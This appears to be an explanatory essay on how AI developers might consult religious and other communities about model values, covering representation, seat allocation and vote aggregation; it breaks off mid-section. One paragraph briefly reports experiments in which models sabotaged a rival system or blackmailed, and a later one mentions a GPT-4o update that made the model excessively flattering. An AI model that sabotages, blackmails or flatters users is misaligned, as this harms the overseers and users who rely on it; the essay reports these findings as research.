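# Consulting religious and other value-holding communities on the values of AI systems

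## What it means to consult a community about an AI system's values

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models, and users ask them questions that people have never agreed on, such as whether to forgive a brother, how strictly to raise a child, and what happens to people after they die. An assistant's answers to such questions lean one way or another, so its developer has to decide which way. Some developers now put those decisions in writing, as Anthropic does in its constitution and OpenAI does in its Model Spec (short for "model specification").

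Since 2026 some developers have also sought help from value-holding communities, which are groups whose members share a religious, secular, Indigenous or philosophical tradition or commitment that guides how they live. Anthropic's announcement *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes dialogues with more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. A developer that consults such a community asks for its views but still makes the decision itself. Whether consultation can make any difference depends on how a model acquires its values and at what points someone outside the company could change them.

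### How a model comes by its values

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a vast collection of human writing. According to Anthropic, it also picks up ways of speaking, reasoning and choosing. The collection includes sermons, condolence letters, and quarrels between believers and atheists, so religious communities have already contributed to these models, mostly without knowing it. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that many people whose web pages are in these collections never agreed to this and are not aware of it.

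After pretraining, a model can continue a condolence letter in a priest's voice or a sceptic's. It has no settled manner, and the developer supplies one through further training. Outside input has four entry points in this later work: the written specification, the training data, the tests, and the rules for particular products. Each takes input in a different form, and developers may be unable to use what a community offers in the wrong form.

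Suppose somebody types, "My father died on Tuesday. I keep wondering where he is now." The assistant can't tell whether the writer is a practising Catholic, a lifelong atheist using a common phrase, or someone who left a church years ago and isn't sure. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic that January, suggests imagining a thousand different users sending the same message, because a model's way of answering works as a policy towards all of them. "He is with God" and "nobody knows" will each comfort some of the thousand and offend others.

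For a specification, which is made up of principles, a community might propose that the model follow a mourner's own words about death and neither affirm nor deny an afterlife until the mourner shows what they believe. Anthropic's constitution covers similar cases but doesn't settle this one. It discusses a user whose pet died of a preventable illness. The model shouldn't necessarily claim that nothing could have been done, but it may point out that hindsight brings a clarity nobody had at the time. The constitution also lets the model explain a tarot card without discussing whether tarot works, since the context makes the framework clear. By the same reasoning, the model could explain purgatory to someone who asks what Catholics teach. The mourner's message doesn't establish such a framework, so a chaplain's experience might help in deciding how the model should respond.

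The wording of a community's principle matters a great deal. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers on how to make AI systems act according to human values. They observe that guidelines too often state values in vague language, which leaves developers to interpret them, perhaps differently each time. "Be compassionate", for example, would leave engineers to decide everything that matters in the mourner's case. One remedy is to include worked examples. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes these as short prompts, usually with one reply that complies with the principle and one that violates it. The examples are often close to the line between complying and violating. A community could use nearly the same format by sending its principle with a good and a bad reply to the mourner.

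A rule can also be too specific. Askell and colleagues worry about training a model to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person. The model might learn to care more generally about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. A rule like "Always refer the bereaved to clergy" would carry the same risk.

Training data includes judgements and examples. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes two or more replies to the same message and a paid worker marks the best one. A second model learns from many of these marks to predict which reply a worker would prefer, and the developer trains the first model to write replies that the second scores highly. A model can also do the marking. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes on his blog, Anthropic describes Claude ranking its own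 replies by how well they fit the character the company wants, while researchers check how each trait affects the model's behaviour.

At this point, a community can contribute ratings. Its members could read five replies to the mourner and rank them. But Ziems and colleagues caution that a project manager or client, rather than the people who apply the labels, often chooses the values behind them. If twenty hospital chaplains ranked replies using a scoring guide that put brevity first, they would mostly teach the model to be brief.

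Ratings may be less valuable than the reasons and stories a community can offer. For Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the company's researchers placed models in staged scenarios that tempted them to misbehave, for example by sabotaging a rival system. Training on examples in which the model resisted cut the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the replies so that the model also reasoned about its values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%. In a further experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving admirably cut a blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These results are suggestive for religious traditions, which have many reasons and stories to draw on. But a developer ran these tests on its own models, and the tests didn't measure how models treat bereaved people. They don't show that tact spreads through training in the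 same way.

A test needs questions and a standard for marking each answer. OpenAI has released a set of tests, Model Spec Evals, designed to cover as many of the specification's statements as possible with a small number of scenarios. The mourner's two sentences would make a fair test question, as would variants in which he mentions a mosque or says prayer never did anything for him. A reply might fail if it presents an afterlife as fact or corrects a belief the mourner has just expressed.

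A test affects a model only if the developer retrains it or withholds it because of a bad result. Developers can also train a model to do well on a particular test without improving its conduct elsewhere. Anthropic found that training on prompts very similar to its blackmail scenarios lowered the blackmail rate but did not improve results on a separate assessment of the model's conduct. A community that has written twenty questions would therefore be wise to give the developer only ten and keep the rest for testing.

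Product rules work outside the model, through the usage policies, memory features, monitoring and standing instructions that surround it in a product. Companies that build services on Claude, known as operators in Anthropic's terminology, write their own standing instructions and can widen or narrow what the model does by default, within Anthropic's policies. Askell and colleagues say the model should simply follow an instruction to avoid emotionally difficult topics. An airline's assistant might therefore offer the mourner a sentence of sympathy and go back to the booking, while a diocese could build an assistant that offers him a prayer for the dead. The usable input here is a rule for one product. The rule applies only to that product's users, but a community that becomes an operator writes it itself.

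### A sample of the public, or a community

A developer could ask a demographically representative sample of a thousand people how an assistant should answer the mourner. Public-input experiments work roughly like this. Participants speak only for themselves, the developer can count the answers, and nobody has to decide who represents whom. But a faith that makes up half a per cent of the population would supply about five of the thousand, and those five may never have sat with a bereaved family.

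Unlike a sample that includes some of its members, a community has institutions, often texts, and people whose authority to interpret them the members more or less recognise. Jewish custom, for instance, sets aside seven days of mourning at home after a burial, and visitors traditionally wait for the mourner to speak first. A poll would be unlikely to turn up this usable idea about how to answer a grieving person. An institution can also complain, and it may still exist in three years, when the developer has replaced the model several times.

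Meeting with people from a community creates a problem for the developer that sampling avoids. Whoever attends makes a "representative claim" to speak for the community, and its members may reject that claim. A bishop and a parishioner, for example, may want different things from the assistant.

Either method goes wrong when people don't know what they could ask for. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes how survey after survey in American anti-poverty programmes found that poor housewives most wanted small playgrounds. Most of the women didn't know their options and assumed that a small request stood the best chance. Arnstein argues that playgrounds might not have ranked so high if the women had known that free health insurance was possible. Similarly, a congregation that has heard only of a constitution will propose wording for it, but not changes to the tests or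 the training data.

### How much power the outsiders hold

Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban districts. She was critical of much of what officials called participation, and defined the term as citizen power. Her ladder has eight rungs, ordered by how far citizens determine the outcome. The right-hand column below applies each rung to an imaginary developer writing a rule about mourners.

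| Rung | What citizens get | The rule about mourners |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Seats on a committee that exists to win their support | The developer shows clergy a finished rule and publishes the group photograph |
| 2. Therapy | Treatment for their supposed failings | Staff answer complaints about the assistant's tone with a class on how to phrase questions |
| 3. Informing | Information, with no channel for reply | The developer publishes the rule |
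| 4. Consultation | A hearing, with no assurance that it counts | The developer asks imams and humanist celebrants for their views, then decides alone |
| 5. Placation | A standing right to advise, or a few seats that the majority can outvote | A religious panel drafts the rule and the developer may discard the draft |
| 6. Partnership | Power to negotiate and make trade-offs | The rule changes only when the developer and the communities' delegates agree |
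| 7. Delegated power | Most of the seats | Delegates hold the majority of votes on the rule |
| 8. Citizen control | Full managerial power | The communities run the assistant |

Arnstein calls the bottom two rungs of her ladder non-participation and the next three, up to placation, tokenism. A developer that asks for views but keeps the decision may be at consultation or placation. Co-decision, in which outsiders hold votes or a veto over the decision, properly begins at partnership. Votes alone aren't enough, since Arnstein's own example of placation is a few hand-picked members whom the majority can always outvote.

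By that measure, neither company's published procedure for its general-purpose models goes beyond placation. OpenAI lets any employee propose changes to the Model Spec and draws on public feedback, but a broad group from across the company's departments approves the final text. Askell and colleagues name three parties whose instructions Claude gives weight to: Anthropic, operators and users. A religious body can be an operator or a user, but it has no separate role as a religious body.

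Arnstein thought consultation on its own was a sham. This abuse is now also called participation-washing, which means presenting a process as participatory when the participants could change little. But one of her own examples shows that consultation can change a plan even when nothing obliges the planners to listen. Planners in Denver assumed that residents who were overcharged by local shops needed consumer education. The residents replied that those shops gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead.

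The ladder also fits AI imperfectly. Arnstein's residents wanted power over programmes for their own neighbourhoods, whereas a general-purpose assistant answers everybody. A church that could veto how the assistant talks about death would also have power over what it says to grieving atheists, so a higher rung is not obviously better. Communities also have powerful and powerless members of their own. Arnstein warned that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, and she named the church as another institution where priests and lay people were demanding power. A bishops' conference could reach the partnership rung with a developer while its parishioners stayed at the bottom.

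### Three questions for the evidence

Judging any real arrangement requires knowing whom the developer asks, whether the answers change the model, and whether the arrangement lasts. A published guest list helps identify whom the developer asked, but it can't show whether the communities accept those guests as their representatives.

Change in the model is harder to establish, because a developer can add a sentence to its specification without changing how the model behaves. OpenAI says its models can fall short of its own specification because training lags behind revisions, teaches unintended behavior or misses situations that arise only in use. It adds that a model can give right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models keep to their developers' specifications, cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering,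 although the Model Spec prohibited this. Checking for a change requires sending the model the mourner's message before and after the consultation and comparing the replies. Even then, a difference could come from other changes the developer made in the meantime.

Durability means that a partnership keeps meeting, keeps its members and keeps affecting decisions after its founders leave and its first funding ends. This matters because developers revise their specifications. OpenAI released the Model Spec in May 2024 and had revised it twice by the end of April 2025, and Askell and colleagues expect to keep revising theirs. A principle about grief that a community discussed with a developer could be dropped from the next version, with nobody still involved who remembers why it was included.

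## Choosing whom to consult and deciding who speaks for them

A developer that wants help with the mourner's message can invite perhaps two dozen people to a meeting and still let everyone speak. It could learn about grief from hundreds of traditions, and the members of each one disagree among themselves. Most of the people who could help will be left out, and how the developer chooses participants will shape the advice it hears.

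### Whom companies notice

By default, companies listen to whoever can help or hurt them. In *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (1997), the management scholars Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed that three attributes determine which stakeholders get a manager's attention: power, legitimacy and urgency. A stakeholder is anyone who can affect a company or is affected by it. Stakeholders have power if they can make the company do something it otherwise wouldn't, legitimacy if people generally regard their claim as proper, and urgency if the claim can't wait and matters greatly to them. The more of these attributes managers perceive in a stakeholder, the higher the priority, or "salience", they give it.

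For an AI company, the Vatican plausibly has power, legitimacy and urgency. A pope who publishes an encyclical on AI, as Leo XIV did in 2026, leads an old and respected institution and can bring the subject to the attention of legislators and customers within a day. An association of hospice chaplains has legitimacy but little else, so a company can choose whether to consult it. Mitchell and his co-authors also described stakeholders with legitimate, urgent claims but no power, such as the residents of Alaska's Prince William Sound, who had to rely on the state government and the courts to press their case after the Exxon Valdez oil spill.

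This theory describes managers' perceptions and doesn't establish who deserves a hearing. It is useful here for predicting whom a company will consult if nobody thinks hard about selection. Managers at different levels of one organisation also judge salience differently, so the choice may depend on which team makes it.

### Speaking for others

Anyone who is consulted will seem to speak for somebody. In national politics, an election usually settles who that is. Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, argues that even an elected politician only makes a representative claim, which people can reject. He divides the claim into five parts: a maker presents a subject to an audience as standing for an object, which is related to a referent.

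Suppose a diocesan press office (the maker) presents its bishop (the subject) to an AI developer (the audience) as the voice of Catholics who want to hear about the resurrection when they grieve (the object). The referent is the actual Catholics of the diocese, some of whom do not want this. The object is always an incomplete portrayal of the referent.

Fossen, in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, amends this account by distinguishing two activities that are both called representation: acting for people and portraying them as something. When the bishop tells the developer that Catholics find prayers for the dead consoling, he portrays them, and the developer can check what he says by asking some Catholics. When he agrees on their behalf to a rule about mourners, he acts for them and needs some authority to do so. Consultation can rely largely on portrayals, but co-decision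 also requires authority to act for others, because a delegate's vote commits them.

Members of a community can dispute a claim to speak for them, or "read it back", as Saward puts it. He imagines them retorting, "who are you to tell me what I want?" But they have to hear the claim first, and one made in a company's meeting room may never reach them. A developer's acceptance of a bishop as a spokesman also doesn't show that Catholics accept him. In his later *Making Representations*, Saward holds that a claim gains some democratic legitimacy when an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. A developer that took this seriously would publish who attended and whom they claimed to speak for, and would give members time to object.

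### Representing viewpoints instead of people

*Discursive Representation* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2008) opens with the singer Bono's remark that he represented a lot of people in Africa who had no voice, to which he added, "They haven't asked me to represent them." Dryzek and Niemeyer think his claim makes most sense if he represents a discourse about Africa, meaning a shared way of understanding an issue. A discourse includes assumptions about what exists, who can act, what motivates them and how they relate to one another, along with favourite metaphors. Discourses about death differ on these points, for example on whether prayers or offerings can still help the dead.

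Dryzek and Niemeyer propose giving seats to discourses, not necessarily in proportion to how many people subscribe to each. Part of their case is that a forum should expose a proposal to criticism from every viewpoint, and this depends more on having a good advocate for each viewpoint than on how many people hold it. Even a viewpoint that nobody holds can be useful. The Catholic Church used to appoint a Devil's Advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood, and they remark that saints proliferated after John Paul II abolished the post. Proportional seats can also do harm, because a group that leans one way at the start tends to lean further that way after discussion.

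They also argue that one person usually holds several discourses at once. A Catholic nurse may believe in the resurrection and also believe, as a nurse, that she shouldn't bring it up at a patient's bedside. A seat for "Catholics" would probably represent only the first belief. Their proposal also doesn't need an electoral roll, which suits a general-purpose assistant because nobody could list everyone its answers affect.

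A discourse has no members who meet, so nobody can dismiss an advocate who represents it badly. Somebody also has to decide which discourses exist, and Dryzek and Niemeyer admit that their method risks giving power to social scientists who answer to no one. The risk is greater if the developer pays the social scientists.

### Five selection procedures

Personal invitation and referral is the cheapest way to choose whom to consult. Staff write to people they know or have read, ask each of them for further names, and stop when they have enough guests. In Christian Today's *The Catholic Church wants to have a say*, Philip Larrey, a priest who teaches at Boston College, described Catholic influence on AI similarly, saying that individuals used their "networks, friendships and relationships" without a unified effort. The guests tend to be articulate and well prepared. But they recommend people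 similar to themselves, so referral misses those who don't work in the company's language, hold no academic or clerical post, or have no friends at the company because they dislike it.

When institutions nominate participants, the developer lists the bodies it recognises and asks each to send someone chosen by its own rules. Participants in the 2026 "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in New York came from bodies of this sort. According to The Indian Express' *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*, these included the Sikh Coalition, the Greek Orthodox Archdiocese of America and the Hindu Temple Society of North America. Nomination leaves out anyone an institution would rather not send. It also favours traditions that have a central body. Hinduism has none, and most Hindus live far from North America, where the temple society is based.

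In an open call, the developer publishes its question and a deadline, anyone may write in or apply, and staff then sort the replies. Scientific American's *Should religious thinkers help shape AI?* put that question to readers in 2026. One self-described atheist answered that every human being had a right to take part, while another reader dismissed scripture as fiction. A handful of replies can't show what the public thinks, but these illustrate that volunteers are people who read the magazine and already have a firm opinion. People with no time, no internet connection or no idea that the question concerns them don't reply. If a thousand people apply for 24 seats, the developer still has to choose among them.

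Random selection with quotas takes the choice away from both staff and volunteers. Organisers draw a large sample from the population, ask who would be willing to come, and pick from those people so that the final group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex, education and income. Dryzek and Niemeyer put the usual size at 15 to 20 people. A group this small will often miss rare views. If one person in fifty holds a view, a pure lottery for 24 seats leaves it out 62% of the time, and a 95% chance of including it would require drawing 149 people. Quotas help only with the traits they name, and even a few traits can produce more combinations than there are seats. Two sexes, three age bands and seven religious categories make 42 combinations, too many for 24 seats. People of different ages and incomes also don't necessarily think differently about a subject such as death.

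Sampling by viewpoint is the procedure that fits Dryzek and Niemeyer's theory, and their main tool for it is Q methodology. Researchers collect several hundred statements on the issue from sources such as discussion groups, letters pages and speeches, and cut them down to between 35 and 60. Perhaps several hundred people then sort the statements from "most agree" to "most disagree". The researchers use a statistical technique called factor analysis to find clusters of people who sorted in similar ways, and describe a discourse from each cluster's typical ordering. They then score how close each participant is to each discourse, and those with the highest scores become its candidates for a seat.

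In a study of Russian political discourses from the late 1990s, two people tied as the closest match to a discourse favouring economic development under a disciplined autocracy. One was a student, and the other was a construction worker who said he didn't care about politics, so no party or church would have nominated him.

The method can select people who score high but aren't articulate. Choosing the highest scorers can also mean choosing extremists, so Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest a second chamber of people who share two or more discourses. According to Participedia, a reference site on public participation, people with no interest in a topic find the sorting harder, and their results mean less. The method also relies on written statements, so someone whose understanding of death consists mainly in knowing how to wash a body may find little of it on the cards.

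### Filling 24 seats

A numerical example shows how much the procedure matters. Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues (2025) sorted the world's population into seven categories in *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020*, a report for the Pew Research Center, an American polling and demographic institute. The "religiously unaffiliated" category covers atheists, agnostics and people who say their religion is nothing in particular. The table divides 24 seats among the seven categories equally, then by population under two different rounding rules.

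| Category | Share of world population, 2020 | Equal seats | By population, largest remainders | By population, Sainte-Laguë |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 28.8% | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Muslims | 25.6% | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Religiously unaffiliated | 24.2% | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Hindus | 14.9% | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Buddhists | 4.1% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Other religions | 2.2% | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Jews | 0.2% | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Equal division gives each category three seats and leaves three over. The table gives the extra three to "other religions" because that category combines Baha'is, Daoists, Jains, Shintoists, Sikhs, Wiccans, Zoroastrians and many folk traditions. Its six seats are still too few for each of the seven named religions to have one. Sikhs outnumber Jews, but they share a category while Jews have three seats to themselves, so whoever draws up the categories decides much of how the seats are distributed.

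This rule gives the largest traditions the least representation per member. Each Christian seat represents some 770 million people and each Jewish seat about 5 million. The three Christian seats could easily go to a Catholic, an Orthodox and a Protestant from Europe or the United States, although Hackett and colleagues found that more Christians live in sub-Saharan Africa (30.7%) than in any other region.

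Jews lose all their seats if seats are allocated by population, because they are entitled to only a twentieth of one. The rounding rule determines whether the last seat goes to Hindus or to "other religions". Under largest remainders, each category first gets the whole number in its entitlement, and the leftover seats go to the largest fractions. Hindus are entitled to 3.58 seats and other religions to 0.53, so Hindus get the last seat. The Sainte-Laguë method, which some parliaments use, divides each category's population share by 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on and gives seats to the 24 largest results. The last seat then goes to other religions, because their first seat scores 2.2 and a fourth Hindu seat scores 14.9 ÷ 7, or 2.13. If the estimate for other religions had been 2.1%, Hindus would have kept the seat. Population figures aren't accurate enough for a tenth of a percentage point to decide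 a seat, as the pandemic delayed censuses in at least 65 countries.

Seats by viewpoint don't fit in the table, because nobody can know in advance which traditions will get them. Suppose, to invent a result, that a Q study of the mourner's message turned up six viewpoints:

- The assistant should speak from the mourner's own tradition.
- It should say only what the evidence supports.
- It should listen and offer no view.
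- It should explain what the family must now do for the dead.
- It should send him to a human being.
- It shouldn't offer condolences at all, since a machine can't mean them.

Each viewpoint gets four seats. If 60% of people favour listening, they get four seats instead of the 14 that proportionality would give them. If 2% object to machine condolences altogether, they also get four, instead of one or none. The four people who best represent duties to the dead might be a Jew, a Muslim, a Hindu and a Daoist, or all four might be Hindus. A quarter of humanity is Muslim, yet it could easily happen that no Muslim gets a seat. A Muslim organisation would be right to complain, even if every argument Muslims make about grief had a capable advocate in the room.

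### Whether religions are units at all

Both ways of allocating seats to traditions assume that religions are separate things a developer can count. Scholars of religion have disputed this assumption for decades. The Korea Times' *Tech companies turn to religion to make AI moral* cites the historian of religion Jonathan Z. Smith's 1982 remark that people have imagined gods throughout history, but the West has had "only the last few centuries in which to imagine religion". In the same article, Tomoko Masuzawa, who wrote *The Invention of World Religions*, says that Buddhists and Hindus didn't regard their traditions as clearly bounded before European scholars arrived.

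Japan shows the difficulty of allocating seats by religious category. Many Japanese visit a Shinto shrine at New Year and bury their parents with Buddhist rites, yet most of the country is counted as religiously unaffiliated. The same family could therefore fall under three rows of the table. Hackett and colleagues also define Jews in two ways, relying mainly on self-identification outside Israel and on the state's population register within it.

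The anthropologist Webb Keane has a different complaint, about what a company wants from the people it consults. He told the Associated Press, in a story carried by The Korea Times, that people conventionally think of religion as a rule book, and that this picture really fits the scriptural, Abrahamic religions. A developer looking for moral principles will find them most easily among Christians, Jews and Muslims, and may distort traditions that don't see themselves chiefly as systems of ethics.

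Masuzawa's history seems less damaging to consultation than Keane's point. Wherever the categories came from, people now organise under them, build temples in their name and tick them on census forms. Masuzawa says that the whole world seems to have accepted them. A developer can use them as a rough guide to where to look for people, so long as it doesn't assume that a ready-made "Buddhist view" exists. Keane's criticism applies whomever the developer consults, because people can't give a useful answer to the wrong question. If the developer asks a Hindu priest what principle should govern condolence, he may make one up. It may get material for a worked example by asking him instead what he did at the last cremation he attended.

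### Minorities within minorities

People within a tradition also differ in power. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that a liberal state that grants rights to a cultural group may give the group's men more power over its women. Many religious and cultural rules govern family life, including marriage, divorce, custody and inheritance, and the people who negotiate for the group are mostly its older men. Okin wanted women, especially younger women, to take a full part in these negotiations. People also ask chatbots about these family matters. If a tradition's senior clergy are all men, a developer that asks only them how a chatbot should answer a wife who wants a divorce will not hear any women's views.

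Caste raises the same difficulty. At a 1931 London conference on India's future constitution, Gandhi claimed to represent the untouchables, the people at the bottom of the caste order. B. R. Ambedkar, who came from an untouchable family, rejected the claim. The British government then proposed that untouchables elect some legislators of their own. Gandhi fasted in protest, and Ambedkar settled for seats that were reserved for untouchables but left the final choice to all voters, most of them from higher castes. He later complained that the legislators chosen this way were compliant. A developer could repeat the mistake by asking a Hindu federation to nominate its lower-caste delegate.

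Dissenters and former members are even harder to fit into a consultation. An institution has little reason to nominate its critics, and people who have left no longer belong to it. Pew counts them among the unaffiliated, whose numbers grew between 2010 and 2020 largely because people raised as Christians left the religion. Yet someone who left a strict church at twenty may be the person who types the mourner's message, and may know better than a bishop which consoling phrases hurt.

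Reserving seats for dissidents solves part of the problem if their own associations fill the seats. If the developer picks the dissidents itself, it makes its own claim about who really makes up the community, which the community may find insulting. There is also no obvious point at which to stop dividing a community into smaller groups. Dryzek and Niemeyer observe of group representation generally that a single framing of women's interests hides disagreements among women, and that each subgroup contains others. They think mapping the discourses on an issue can reduce this uncertainty but not remove it. In the case of the wife who wants a divorce, such a map would show whether the women of her tradition share one view or hold several.

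### The case for recognised institutions

Despite these objections, nomination by institutions has a great advantage, which is that an institution takes positions in public and can be embarrassed by them. The Indian Express reports that the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints tells its members in its handbook that AI can help with learning and teaching but can't replace divine inspiration. The Southern Baptist Convention passed a resolution in 2023 that called for shaping new technologies before they affect churches. If a delegate of either body told a developer something quite different, members and journalists could point to the text, which they couldn't do with the construction worker who had the high score.

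An institution such as a church can also use its handbook, seminary and weekly services to tell members what it agreed with a developer and to hear what they think of it. How far such an agreement binds members varies. Local Latter-day Saint leaders work from the central handbook, whereas Southern Baptist congregations govern themselves and can ignore the Convention's resolutions. The religiously unaffiliated, nearly a quarter of humanity, have hardly any such institutions. Humanist associations speak for a small and mostly Western part of this group, a large share of which lives in China.

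These strengths suit different tasks. Sampling by viewpoint works better for finding out what is wrong with a draft rule about mourners, because the developer needs a wide range of objections. If the developer wants an agreement that somebody will remember and defend in three years, it needs a counterpart with an office and a membership. It could also divide the seats, giving 12 to institutions, eight to viewpoints and four to groups that the institutions tend to leave out, though the theory gives no reason to prefer those numbers.

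Secrecy can cancel the advantage of consulting institutions. Christian Today reports that the Minerva Dialogues, an annual meeting of technology leaders and Catholic prelates in Rome, has no website and follows the Chatham House rule. Under that rule, participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Guests probably speak more frankly as a result. But if someone there tells an AI company what grieving Catholics want to hear, Catholics who learn of it can't find out who said it or tell that person they were wrong.

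## Whether conflicting values can be combined in one system

The people in a developer's 24 seats will disagree no matter how it chooses them, and the model will still have to reply. The mourner's message is a fairly easy case, because a reply that follows his own words about death may satisfy nearly all of them. Assisted dying is harder. Suppose a woman with terminal cancer lives in a country where doctors may lawfully help such patients to die, and she asks the assistant how people apply. Some communities will object if it tells her, and others will object if it doesn't.

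### Agreeing on principles, or only on cases

The political philosopher John Rawls argued that people with incompatible religions could live under the same laws through an "overlapping consensus", in which they agree on principles for a limited subject, each for their own religious or philosophical reasons, and keep the beliefs that divide them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, applies this idea to AI, using human rights as the main example. Some people support human rights because they hold life sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have a good record of preventing harm. Scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. A developer that relies on this agreement to stop its model from helping torturers therefore imposes its values on almost nobody.

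The consensus fails when people use the same word to mean different things. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on five principles, including justice and privacy, but disagreed widely about what these meant and how to apply them. Agreeing on "human dignity" would not settle the woman's question either. The Catholic Church condemns assisted dying as an offence against dignity, while a Swiss association that arranges it calls itself Dignitas. In 1997 Rawls and five other philosophers asked the US Supreme Court to recognise a dying patient's right to assisted suicide. The country's Catholic bishops argued the opposite, and all nine justices upheld the state bans.

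The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people can often agree on a particular decision without agreeing on the reasons for it, as when judges agree on who should win a case but not on a theory of why. A Catholic and a humanist could both approve of answering the mourner with "I'm so sorry. What was he like?" The Catholic may think it wrong to presume on God's judgement of the dead man, and the humanist may think there is no afterlife to discuss. The developer could put the reply in its specification as a worked example without giving a reason for it. Sunstein thought that leaving out such reasons showed respect, because the side that loses a dispute loses only that case and isn't told that its deepest beliefs are false.

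Agreement about cases does not settle a new case that resembles two others with different answers. All the communities might approve of giving a dying patient a hospice's phone number and of refusing a healthy teenager who asks how to die, but the woman's question resembles both. Leaving out the reasons is also a particular problem when training a language model, because Anthropic's misconduct tests suggest that a model learns much more from examples that include the reasoning. A developer could attach both the Catholic's reason and the humanist's to the same reply, but the two reasons might then lead the model to different answers in new cases.

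### Fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel, who was then at the AI company DeepMind, argues that developers can't avoid this bargaining by finding the true moral theory and building it into a model. He doubts that any existing theory captures the whole truth about morality, but his main argument would hold even if one did. Reasonable people go on disagreeing about how to live, so a developer that had found the true theory still couldn't convince everyone by evidence and reasoning alone. Building the theory into a powerful technology would therefore mean imposing it on people who reject it. A developer also can't avoid choosing values by letting a model learn from what people do, since people may be doing wrong.

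He concludes that the task is to find a fair way of choosing principles for people who disagree. He considers three methods: looking for an overlapping consensus, asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, and combining their actual views by voting or a similar process.

Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle* (2025), use this argument to criticise two popular goals for AI: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both give too little guidance when a system affects several parties. Helpfulness seems to favour answering the woman, harmlessness may not, and honesty only rules out lying to her. They also argue that neither goal adequately addresses the need to justify the system's conduct to those parties. They would instead align AI with whatever principles a fair process produces.

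A believer could object that the process isn't neutral. The theories Gabriel draws on start from the premise that people are free and equal, and base their principles on what such people could agree on. Believers who put God's command above any human agreement might accept this as a way to live with their neighbours, but not as a way to find out what is right. Gabriel also asks whether an AI that learns values from data should leave out "unreasonable" people, and gives fundamentalists as his example. Whoever decides which people are reasonable decides part of the result. The objection is fair, but it doesn't support building in one true morality, because a developer that took one tradition's commands as true would face the same objection from all the others.

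### Three communities and one question

A more awkward problem is that a fair process can give two answers. Suppose the developer puts the woman's question to three communities, each with one vote. All three agree that the assistant should explain how to apply if and only if the decision is hers to make and informing her is not the same as assisting her.

| | The user's choice governs | Informing is not assisting | The assistant should explain how to apply |
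|---|---|---|---|
| Humanist association | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fellowship of hospice workers | Yes | No | No |
| Church | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The hospice workers think the decision is hers, but that anyone who tells her how to go about it takes part in it. The church sees nothing wrong with stating what the law says, but it believes her life isn't hers to end and wants the assistant to direct her towards care. Each community's position is consistent, yet most communities accept each premise and most reject the conclusion that follows from the two premises.

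Theorists call this the discursive dilemma. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces it to 1986 work on courts by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, and illustrates it with three judges who must decide whether a defendant broke a valid contract. The judges can vote on each premise and deduce the verdict (the premise-based procedure) or vote only on the verdict (the conclusion-based procedure). In the woman's case, voting on the premises leads to an explanation, while voting on the conclusion leads to a refusal.

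In a case like this one, where the conclusion needs both premises, everyone who accepts the conclusion also accepts both premises. So, as *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) points out, the premise-based procedure yields a yes whenever the conclusion-based one does. It can also yield a yes when most voters reject the conclusion. A developer that wanted to inform the woman could therefore improve its chances by asking the communities only about the premises.

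A developer that decides where communities give their input may also be deciding, without realising it, how their views are combined. Communities vote on premises when they write general principles for a specification, because the model draws its own conclusions from those principles, and they vote on conclusions when they rank sample replies. If these three communities did both, the specification would favour explaining the procedure, but the ratings would train the model not to explain it.

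A better voting rule would not remove the difficulty. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no rule can accept every consistent combination of views, count everyone equally, treat every proposition alike, and always return a complete and consistent set of judgements. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) says the general result applies to many otherwise worthy procedures. Consulting more communities doesn't help either. If each community were equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on the two premises, the clash would occur about 9% of the time with three communities and about 25% of the time with a very large number. Real communities don't form their views at random, so these figures show only that the clash needn't be rare.

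Voting on the conclusion respects what most of the communities want the assistant to do, but, as *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) explains, it leaves the premises unspecified. The model would have no agreed reason to give the woman for its refusal, and no principle to apply to the next patient's slightly different question. Voting on the premises supplies both, so it fits better with Gabriel and Keeling's demand for justification, but here it produces a rule that two of the three communities think is wrong. A developer should at least choose the procedure before it knows how anyone will vote.

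### Three kinds of pluralism

So far, the communities have looked for one policy that suits everyone. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model could preserve disagreement instead.

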